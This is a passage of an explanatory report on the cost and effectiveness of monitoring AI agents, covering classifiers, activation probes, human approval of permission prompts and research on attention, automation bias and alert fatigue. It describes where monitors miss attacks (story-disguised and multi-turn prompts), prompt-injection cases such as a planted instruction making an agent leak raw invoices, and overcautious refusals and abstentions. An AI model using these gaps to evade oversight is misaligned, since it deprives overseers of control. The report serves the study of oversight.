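| System | Cost (older system = 100) | Refusals on real traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
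| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% overhead to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, but the 23.7% figure was for a different model. The table allows a fairer comparison. If the older system in the table also added 23.7%, the final one would add 3.5% of that, or about 0.8%, so most of the drop would come from the improved classifiers rather than the change of model. The same classifiers could still add several percent on a model that costs a fifth as much to run as Opus 4.0.

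The fall in wrongful refusals is less certain. Sharma and colleagues estimated that the first version raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, but that is only 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, and the difference was not statistically significant. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the final system would have refused 0.05% of requests. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop, but it is only about a third lower than the 0.073% refused by the older system in the table. The last step, replacing an ordinary first stage with a probe, saved a great deal of money but came with slightly more refusals.

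It is also unclear whether the final system stops more attacks. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The evidence does suggest that the large saving did not reduce security.

### Reading the model's own activations

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect patterns in these numbers that go with harmful content. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. The model computes the activations anyway, so the only extra computation is calculating the score.

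Cunningham and colleagues compare the computing needed for a probe and a separate classifier on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters. A probe on all of Gemma's layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. By the same method, Gemma needs about 54 billion. The separate classifier therefore adds about 15% to the computing, and the probe adds less than 0.001%.

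It is harder for a probe to match a language model on accuracy than on cost. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and compared them with language models instructed to classify the same prompts. The table compares the probe they selected with one of those models, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
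|---|---:|---:|
| Relative cost | under 1/10,000 | 1 |
| False alarms on ordinary coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses on short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses on attacks inside very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses on attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses on attacks disguised as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

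The probe's overall error was 2.64% and the language model's was 2.04%, on a measure that weighs false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as misses. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a cheaper language model, had a higher error than either, at 3.71%. For an operator who rarely meets an attack, the row on ordinary prompts matters most. On those prompts, the probe raises more than twice as many false alarms as Flash, so an alert from it is weaker evidence of harm.

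The researchers also combined the two, using the probe's result when its score was very high or very low and Flash's otherwise. The combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

A probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks inside long prompts, because thousands of harmless tokens outweighed a few harmful ones. The selected probe instead takes the highest score from any stretch of ten tokens. Another probe did well after training on long prompts, but that made training 22 times as expensive. The same weakness could matter for agents, whose trajectories are often long, but Kramár and colleagues tested only users' prompts.

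Only someone with access to a model's activations can use a probe. A company that rents a model through a provider's interface usually lacks that access, so it has to rely on the provider's probes or pay for separate checks. Anthropic's 1% figure also covers only one narrow class of harm. A bank that wants to catch wrongly opened accounts would have to collect its own examples and train its own classifier.

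### What extra spending bought

Adding a more capable second check doesn't always improve a monitor. *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (Iqbal, Asif and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The detector first examines a file without running it. If the result is unclear, it runs the file in a sandbox and then, if necessary, examines the computer's memory. The researchers also tested an optional last step in which a small language model reviews cases where the evidence conflicts.

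They used the F1 score to summarise the detector's accuracy. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It reaches 1 only if the detector catches every harmful file without raising any false alarms.

| | Detector alone | With the language-model reviewer | Sandbox for every file, no reviewer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean cost (assigned units) | 6.65 | 14.07 | 10.00 |
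| 95th-percentile delay | 0.22 s | 22.75 s | 0.26 s |
| Recall | 88.3% | 93.6% | 93.0% |
| Precision | 99.9% | 94.7% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 0.9376 | 0.9417 | 0.9635 |

The reviewer doubled the mean cost and made the slowest decisions about a hundred times slower, but raised F1 by only 0.0041. Among 12,439 files, it caught 330 pieces of ransomware that the detector had missed, but it also wrongly flagged 320 harmless files, which raised the number of false alarms from 4 to 324.

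Half of the files in the test were ransomware, so each extra detection came with about one extra false alarm. Most operators would accept that. But if one file in 1,000 were ransomware, each extra detection would come with about 970 extra false alarms, and precision would fall from about 58% to about 2%. The F1 score does not show this because it depends on the mix of files in the test.

Running every file in the sandbox would have been a better use of the money, because it caught nearly as much ransomware as the reviewer did, at a lower cost and with almost no false alarms. This fits signal detection theory, since the sandbox supplies new evidence while the reviewer only reconsiders evidence the detector already has. But more evidence doesn't always help. When the researchers added the memory check for every file, the cost rose to 12 units and F1 fell to 0.9364, because the memory data was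 almost useless for telling the files apart.

The cost units are weights that the researchers chose, with each turn by the language model counting as five units, so the doubling does not mean that the monetary cost doubled. The reviewer, a small model on a local computer, added about 21 seconds to each file it reviewed, and the detector sent it 31% of all files. An agent that had to wait for such a reviewer on 31% of its actions would lose about 22 minutes in a 200-action run. The delays appear to leave out the minutes that a file can spend in the sandbox. A larger model might make better decisions, and faster hardware would shorten the wait.

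A monitor can need very little computing. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested a rule-based monitor that takes about 7 microseconds per run. It makes the agent abstain (give no answer) after a second tool error or if the answer contains a number that no tool returned. With an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%.

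Most of that improvement came from answering less often. The monitor made the agent abstain on 33.5% of 600 tasks. Abstaining on the same number of tasks at random would have cut wrong answers to 37.1%, so only about 4 of the 23 percentage points came from telling wrong answers from right ones. The rule about tool errors picked out bad runs, but the rule about numbers did worse than chance, partly because list numbering and parts of dates triggered it.

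Gurram then rescored 475 of the tasks with a stricter program that checked the tool calls and their results. The monitor had stopped 186 of these tasks. Without the monitor, the agent answered 100 of the 186 wrongly, fewer than the roughly 130 expected in a random choice of 186 tasks. Correct answers fell from 144 without the monitor to 41 with it, though some of that difference came from ordinary variation between runs. If a person had to finish each of the 201 tasks that the agent abandoned in the full test, at five minutes each, the work would take about 17 hours, which makes the 7 microseconds negligible by comparison.

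### Code or a model call

Operators could avoid many model calls if they knew which rules a few lines of code can check. Rhodes gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check the deadline in microseconds, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement, and a language model takes seconds and uses tokens to do it.

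The two possible mistakes have different consequences. If the firm uses a model to compare the dates, it wastes a call. If it uses code to decide what is material, the code might pass any disclosure that mentions a conflict, and the firm would repeatedly miss the same kind of violation without noticing. Wasted calls can also cause long delays. If each action has to meet 20 conditions and a model takes two seconds to check each one, running the checks one after another adds 40 seconds per action and more than two hours to a run of 200 actions.

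Rhodes compared ways of making this choice automatically for 73 conditions from the rules of a credit agent:

| When to use code | Model calls avoided | Judgement conditions wrongly left to code |
|---|---:|---:|
| Never | 0% | 0 |
| At least three of four models say code is enough | 73% | 9 |
| All four models say code is enough | 56% | 7 |
| The code itself passes a set of tests | 27% | 3 |

In the last method, a model writes the check and the system tests it. The check must read only fields that the agent cannot alter, its result must change when those fields change, and its result must stay the same when the record is reworded. This rules out, for example, a check that reads a "consent given" field that the agent fills in itself.

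Requiring all four models to agree avoids 21 more model calls per action than the tests do, but it leaves code to check four more conditions that require judgement. If a call costs 1 cent, this saves 21 cents per action. That is worthwhile only if checking those four conditions with code causes less than 21 cents of expected harm per action, which seems unlikely for an agent that lends money.

These counts come from one small set of rules, and the labels supplied with it marked only 24 as needing judgement. A person could also sort 73 conditions in an afternoon. Rhodes replies that regulated firms face thousands of rules they did not write, and that an agent may have to apply new ones as it runs. A firm with a short, stable list should probably still sort it by hand.

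Some vendors offer small specialised models as a compromise between code and a large model. TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* quotes Atindriyo Sanyal, a co-founder of the monitoring company Galileo, who said in June 2026 that using one language model to judge another does not scale to millions of transactions. Galileo sells a small model as the alternative. TechTarget reports that the savings from such models are still hard to quantify and that the models have not yet proved reliable at scale.

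### When monitoring costs as much as the agent

How a monitor's computing cost compares with the agent's depends mainly on how often the monitor reads the run and which model it uses. An agent rereads its whole history at every step, so over 200 equal steps it reads 20,100 steps' worth of text. A monitor that rereads the run before every action reads the same amount, so if it uses the same model, it roughly doubles the cost of reading. Kramár and colleagues likewise estimate that using a comparably capable model to check every interaction could double the cost.

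If the monitor reads the finished run only once, it reads 200 steps' worth of text, or 1% as much as the agent. If the monitor's model is a tenth of the price of the agent's, checking every action adds about 10% to the cost, and one check at the end adds about 0.1%. Caching would change these figures because it lets a provider reuse earlier processing of repeated text, which makes rereading cheaper for both the agent and the monitor.

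Partnership on AI's claim is therefore right about the most thorough design, in which a model as capable as the agent checks every action before it happens, but wrong as a general estimate of computing costs. A developer that can put a probe in front of a larger classifier may pay about 1% of the cost of the model being guarded, and even Anthropic's first version cost less than a quarter as much as its model. Companies that rent their models will often pay more than 1%, because they have to run a separate model as the first stage.

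The claim is much stronger once it includes the cost of human review. The operator choosing between settings A and B spends $1,000 a day on 500 agent runs at $2 each. At $5 an alert, reviewing setting B's 107 alerts costs about $535 a day, roughly half the cost of running the agents. Reviewing setting A's 1,009 alerts costs about $5,000 a day, or five times the cost of running the agents. This operator would save far more by halving the false alarms than by making the monitor free to run. Under setting A, spending another $200 a day on computing, or 20% of the agents' bill, would pay for itself if it removed 40 false alarms a day without adding misses.

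## Experiments on people who review alerts and approve actions

Human review can cost more than the agent and the monitor combined, and it is worth the money only if reviewers stop the harmful actions they see. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, most people approved a dangerous command when it appeared among an agent's routine requests. Older experiments on attention and unreliable alarms help explain why.

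### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment, where they answered permission prompts for commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

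Of the 1,053 testers, 143 blocked the command, or 13.6% (95% interval 12% to 16%). Auto mode, in which a classifier decides in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows from that:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
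| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. Commands that got past the classifier were evidently harder for people to catch too, so a company would gain little by keeping routine approvals as a backup.

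The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. It is hard to tell how much of the testers' decline was due to fatigue. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, and they may have been careless from the start. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it placed the command at random or how many testers reached 50 prompts.

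### Would the result hold elsewhere?

The testers were not working on their own projects, so a bad approval did them no harm. A developer whose own customer database was at risk might read more carefully and would know which folders matter. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. Even if developers caught twice as many dangerous commands in their own work, they would still catch only 27%.

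Each person saw only one planted danger, so the results are consistent with either everyone having a 14% chance of noticing or a seventh of the testers noticing nearly everything. If the second is true, an operator could use planted tests to find the careful reviewers and give them the riskiest approvals. Most users probably encounter dangers far less often than once per session, and people tend to miss rare things more often, so the rate of noticing in ordinary use could be below 13.6%.

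Anthropic sells the product that did better. An outside vendor recorded the testers' answers, which gives some protection against bias, but Anthropic doesn't explain who chose the dangerous commands or how closely those commands resembled the cases its engineers had used to develop the classifier. When Ji and colleagues tested auto mode on requests where the right and wrong targets looked alike, it missed 81% of the unsafe actions. A human approver who knew which jobs belonged to whom might have done better, but their test didn't include any.

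Auto mode's missing false-alarm rate matters more, because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. If auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless commands, as it did in Anthropic's earlier test, it raises one false alarm in every five sessions of 50 commands. At the 20% rate that Ji and colleagues measured, it would raise ten in every session, and many users would switch it off. Anthropic doesn't give the testers' false-alarm rate either. Their refusals were strong evidence of danger if they refused almost no harmless prompts, but no evidence if they also refused 14% of those.

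Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. The advice is sensible, because the study's poor result for human review came only from routine prompts. An engineer who examines two production changes a week has more time for each and more reason to expect trouble, though the study did not measure what share of problems that kind of review catches.

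### Fading attention

The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why wartime radar operators seemed to miss more submarines late in their watches. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer for two hours as it moved round a blank dial in small, regular jumps. Twelve times each half-hour, it jumped twice as far, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16% of these double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later one. People who alternated half-hours of watching and rest did not show this decline, and telling watchers whether they had caught each double jump also helped.

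Psychologists still disagree about why watchers miss more signals over time. Watchers may become worse at seeing the signal, which means a worse ROC curve, or they may need more convincing to respond, which means a stricter threshold on the same curve. *A Critical Examination of the Evidence for Sensitivity Loss in Modern Vigilance Tasks* (Thomson, Besner and Smilek, 2016) argues that many experiments can't separate the two. False alarms in those experiments are so rare from the start that they have little room to fall, so a stricter threshold looks like a decline in the ability to see the signal.

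Fading attention explains only part of Anthropic's result. The testers caught only 17% of the dangerous commands even early on, whereas Mackworth's watchers began by catching about 84% of the signals. The watchers knew exactly what to look for, while the testers had a coding task to finish and nobody had told them to expect an attack.

### Rare targets

Double jumps came 24 times an hour, but an agent may go weeks without doing anything harmful. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested the effect of rarity in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) by having people look for a tool among pictures of other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and are quicker to answer "no".

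Fleck and Mitroff disputed this explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). They suspected that people pressed "no" out of habit and noticed the mistake a moment too late. When they let participants correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) then used harder images that resembled baggage X-rays, and people still missed many of the rare targets even when they could correct themselves. These results suggest that delaying an agent's action for a few seconds after approval would help reviewers who notice their slip, but not those who never saw the danger.

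*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies of radiologists, airport screeners and drivers that show the effect also occurs outside the laboratory. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

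*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including pairing searchers and forcing people to answer more slowly. The only one that helped people find more rare targets was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and telling people whether each answer was right. This also increased false alarms, which suggests that it changed people's threshold for reporting a target more than their ability to spot one. An operator could similarly plant bursts of dangerous actions, but reviewers would then refuse more harmless ones.

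The rarity of real alerts may not be enough to make a low threshold a bad choice. About 1% of setting A's alerts were real, and if reviewers behaved like Wolfe's participants, they would recognise 70% of those. Since the monitor's recall was 90%, they would stop 63% of the harm. About 6.5% of setting B's alerts were real, and reviewers might recognise 80% of those. With 70% recall, they would stop 56% of the harm. Setting B would therefore be safer only if setting A's larger workload also tired reviewers. These catch rates are only a rough guide, because Wolfe's participants searched pictures, which is quite different from reading alerts.

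### Crying wolf

Reviewers who know that most alerts are false may respond to fewer of them. In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz called the loss of credibility after a false alarm the false-alarm effect. He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled the threat, and then announced another. Their physical signs of fear were weaker the second time. Weaker fear does not necessarily mean fewer responses, though, since a reviewer can feel calm and still open the alert.

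In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, some of them false. About nine in ten students responded to alarms at roughly the rate that the alarms were true. If a quarter of the alarms were true, for example, they responded to about a quarter of all alarms. At that rate, someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones will ignore about three-quarters of the true ones.

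If reviewers did the same under setting A, they would act on about 1% of alerts. That is probably too low, because a reviewer can open an alert and examine the evidence, while the students had to decide whether to leave their main task. The experiment is a better guide to how a developer responds to an alert while busy with something else.

Missed failures also affect trust, but differently. Researchers distinguish compliance (responding when the system raises an alarm) from reliance (carrying on with other work when it is silent). *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) tested the theory that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. In the experiment, 32 students did a tracking task while an automated aid watched for system failures. The aid that missed failures seemed to reduce only reliance, while the aid that raised false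 alarms reduced both and hurt overall performance more.

This suggests that the harm from a false alarm goes beyond the five minutes a reviewer spends on it. But the students could learn how often the aid failed, because failures were frequent and visible. An agent's operator may never find out about a miss, and so can keep relying on a monitor long after they should have stopped.

The cry-wolf effect doesn't always appear in real work. Wickens and colleagues (2009) looked for it in records of air traffic controllers' responses to collision alerts. Nearly half of the alerts were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts showed little sign of responding worse. Controllers can see the traffic, so they depend less on the alert than a reviewer who knows only what the monitor reports.

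### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong, or to stop looking for other evidence. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft with instruments that always worked. Some also had an automated aid that usually reported problems but sometimes missed them. These students noticed 59% of the problems the aid failed to report, while students without an aid noticed 97% of the same problems. An operator should therefore expect people to look less carefully for harm once they have a monitor.

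People also tend to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. An approval prompt always shows the reviewer the agent's decision first.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how 36 people checked a coding agent's work. Each person completed six short programming tasks. In two of them, the agent's code had a fault that passed the automatic checks. Participants had been warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

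Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Part of the extra five minutes probably went on repairs, so the difference overstates how much extra time careful checking takes. The participants who found faults also spent more of their time not typing, probably while reading and thinking. A manager who judged reviewers by their activity on screen could therefore easily reward those who miss faults.

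Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. They fixed 28% of hidden faults in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second. By the second half they had seen how their first three solutions had really performed, though practice may also have helped.

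### What to show the reviewer

People, like auto mode's classifier, can't always tell from a command's text what it will do. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a user who approves a routine-looking setup script allows whatever code it contains to run.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies actions that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what came before. In one case, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

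The researchers gave four groups of 20 people different versions of the approval screen. Each person judged six harmful requests and six harmless ones:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median decision time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 8% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 10% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 33% | 13% | 39 s |
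| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24% | 14% | 33 s |

The last version told reviewers, for example, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. Reviewers approved fewer harmful requests with it than with the log, but the difference could be due to chance, because the adjusted estimate ranges from 20 points fewer harmful approvals to four points more. The evidence that more information helps is stronger than the evidence that arranging it this way helps. When a violation depended on a connection between several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either version.

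Compared with the short description, the last version prevented 37 of 120 harmful approvals, but it added 17 seconds to each decision and led to seven more refusals of harmless requests. That is worthwhile when half of all requests are harmful, as in the experiment. If one in 10,000 were harmful and people made errors at the same rates, preventing one more harmful approval would take about 150 hours of extra reading and lead to about 1,900 more refusals of harmless requests. At one in 100, it would take about an hour and a half and lead to 19 more refusals. This longer version therefore makes most sense for actions that another check has already marked as risky.

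The screen also depends on a monitor to work out the consequence. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89% of violations. If reviewers stopped 76% of the detected violations and none of the missed ones, they would stop 68% of all violations.

A clearer display can also make people too confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record that Magentic-UI, Microsoft's web-browsing agent, shows its users. The new version listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked each to the evidence. Twelve people used both versions to judge whether the agent's answers were correct.

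With the new version, participants took an average of 230 seconds to identify a wrong answer, down from 271. But their accuracy did not improve meaningfully, with 37 of 48 answers judged correctly compared with 35 before. Their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. The researchers suspect that green ticks contributed to this, because the screen showed one beside each requirement that the agent had recorded as completed.

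### When to interrupt

Checking in the middle of a task can save time if the agent often makes mistakes. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (*When Should Users Check?*, 2025) calculated when an agent should pause for confirmation, using its accuracy at each step and the time needed to check, find an error and redo the work. They tested the resulting schedule of pauses with 48 people in simulated shopping, image-editing and cooking-game tasks.

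The pauses cut the average time to 229 seconds, from 265 with a single check at the end. They saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came midway, but added 4.5% when it came late. Almost every task contained an error, and the researchers set the agent's accuracy at only 87.5% to 93% per step. An agent that fails once in 10,000 steps would rarely need to redo anything, so most pauses would waste time. The main results also concern speed, not the share of errors that people caught.

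Asking people for approval less often doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly about a trip, went beyond what the user had asked for.

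| | User approves every action | Model screens actions first | User sets rules in advance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time spent | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The screening model passed all seven overreaching actions to the user, along with three others. This raised the share of prompts about overreach from 39% to 70%, but participants did not block more of it. Eighteen prompts may have been too few to cause fatigue, so a longer session could give a different result. Some participants may also have welcomed the extra help. For example, 88% of those asked to approve every action let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight.

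People who set rules in advance could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Assignment to groups was not fully random, because Yan assigned later recruits only to this group to increase its size. But the result suggests that people who write a cautious rule may not be cautious when they are later asked to approve an action.

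Warnings that interrupt the user may help more than a notice at the start. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that attackers had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a job applicant's CV changed the agent's ranking of candidates. Of the participants who saw a notice at the start, 8.6% reported anything unusual, compared with 20% of those who saw a reminder beside every answer and 25% of those who had to dismiss an alert.

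The difference between the last two figures may be due to chance. The paper describes groups of about 100 people, but its table of results lists 60 for each of these two conditions. If 60 is correct, the figures differ by only three people. Every task contained an attack, so the study didn't measure how many people would report something unusual on a clean task just because a warning prompted them to. Technical experts noticed slightly fewer attacks than other people, but that difference could also be due to chance. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, stronger programmers found more of the hidden faults.

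### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely, or rely too much, on a system's output.

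These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Article 14 doesn't cover most coding agents or systems that only detect financial fraud, but an agent that decides who gets a loan would probably have to comply.

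Awareness of automation bias is unlikely to be enough to prevent it. In Li and colleagues' study, 76% of participants said they often checked AI output. Participants rated the medical task as the most serious, yet noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it.

Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate. A lender could have an employee approve every decision and call this oversight, even if that employee caught only one bad decision in seven. Planted cases would show whether the oversight was effective, but the Article doesn't explicitly require them. Under the Article, oversight should match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a provider could argue for automating the routine checks and giving people fewer, better-prepared decisions. Regulators have not yet said whether they would accept that argument.

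## Records from deployed agents

Anthropic planted the dangerous command in its experiment, so it knew what each tester should have refused. Records of ordinary use cover far more people, working on projects they care about, but usually nobody knows which requests were dangerous. Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published alongside the experiment in August 2026. In March, Anthropic had reported 93%.

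### Reading a 97% approval rate

Anthropic suspects that many of these users click without reading. But careful users would also approve nearly everything, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who judges perfectly approves 99.9%, and a user who never reads the requests approves 100%.

An automated reviewer at OpenAI approves an even larger share of requests than Claude Code's users do. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs most commands in a sandbox and needs permission to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which a second model decides whether to grant that permission. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. Codex found a safer way to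 continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

The reviewer therefore approved about 99% of requests. In a separate test, it refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. A reviewer can apparently approve almost all ordinary requests and still stop most dangerous actions.

Claude Code's users refuse 3% of its requests, and these refusals are just as hard to interpret. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, refusals outnumber dangerous requests by 30 to one, so nearly all refusals must have another cause, such as a command that was merely wrong or slow.

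Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval and 3% of the commands, so they do not simply defer to the agent. The gap is better evidence that people read plans than that they ignore commands. Rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes to a draft, whereas most commands carry out something the user has already requested. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands needed changing, a fully attentive user would reject them at these rates.

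The testers' poor results are stronger evidence of inattention. Interviews suggest that habits vary a lot, so a single approval rate averages over different habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner considers what each request is for before deciding, another clicks through repeated prompts without looking closely, and a third sometimes switches the prompts off straight away.

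### Approval in advance

The 97% also covers only the prompts that appeared. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Either about a quarter or about half of users have therefore given up most of the protection that the prompts offer, depending on whether those percentages are of users with rules or of all users.

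The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off. OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff, a "sizable minority" of whom let Codex run any command beginning with "python". One configuration file permanently allowed Codex to start another copy of itself without restrictions.

These records are better evidence against routine approvals than the 97% is, because even an attentive developer can't refuse a script that runs without her approval. The rules are sometimes reasonable, though. A developer whose agent works in a disposable sandbox risks little by approving everything inside it, and some of the interviewed practitioners work this way. Anthropic's figures don't separate sandbox users from people who have given an agent unrestricted access to a company laptop.

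### Supervision by experienced users

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's supervision of Claude Code changes as they use it more. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common. People with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working to the moment it stops, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.)

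Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. This seems plausible, but part of the increase in interruptions probably comes from turning off approval prompts. Users who approve every command have less need to interrupt because they can reject a command at the prompt, an option they lose when they turn prompts off and can only interrupt.

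Users also seem to interrupt mostly to steer the work. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In the largest group, at 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user can correct a bad design halfway through, but a command that deletes a database may finish before the user can interrupt it.

The most experienced users were unusually heavy users and may have supervised their agents differently from the start. The study covered only accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and was published five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and that software is easier to test and review than most work; a bank's compliance officer, for example, can't test an onboarding decision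 by running it.

Anthropic also had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls made through its public interface, which other companies use to build their own agents. Claude identified some form of human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. People therefore seem to supervise individual steps less on complex tasks, where an agent has more ways to go wrong. Both percentages are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

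Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, a run of 200 calls would include one or two irreversible ones, few enough for a person to examine each carefully. A monitor would first have to recognise them, and many would be routine, such as Anthropic's example of an email to a customer. Still, asking for approval only for these calls would interrupt people far less than asking at every step.

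Agents can also ask for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Asking takes few resources, but it works only when the agent is unsure, so an agent that confidently deletes the wrong branch won't ask first.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

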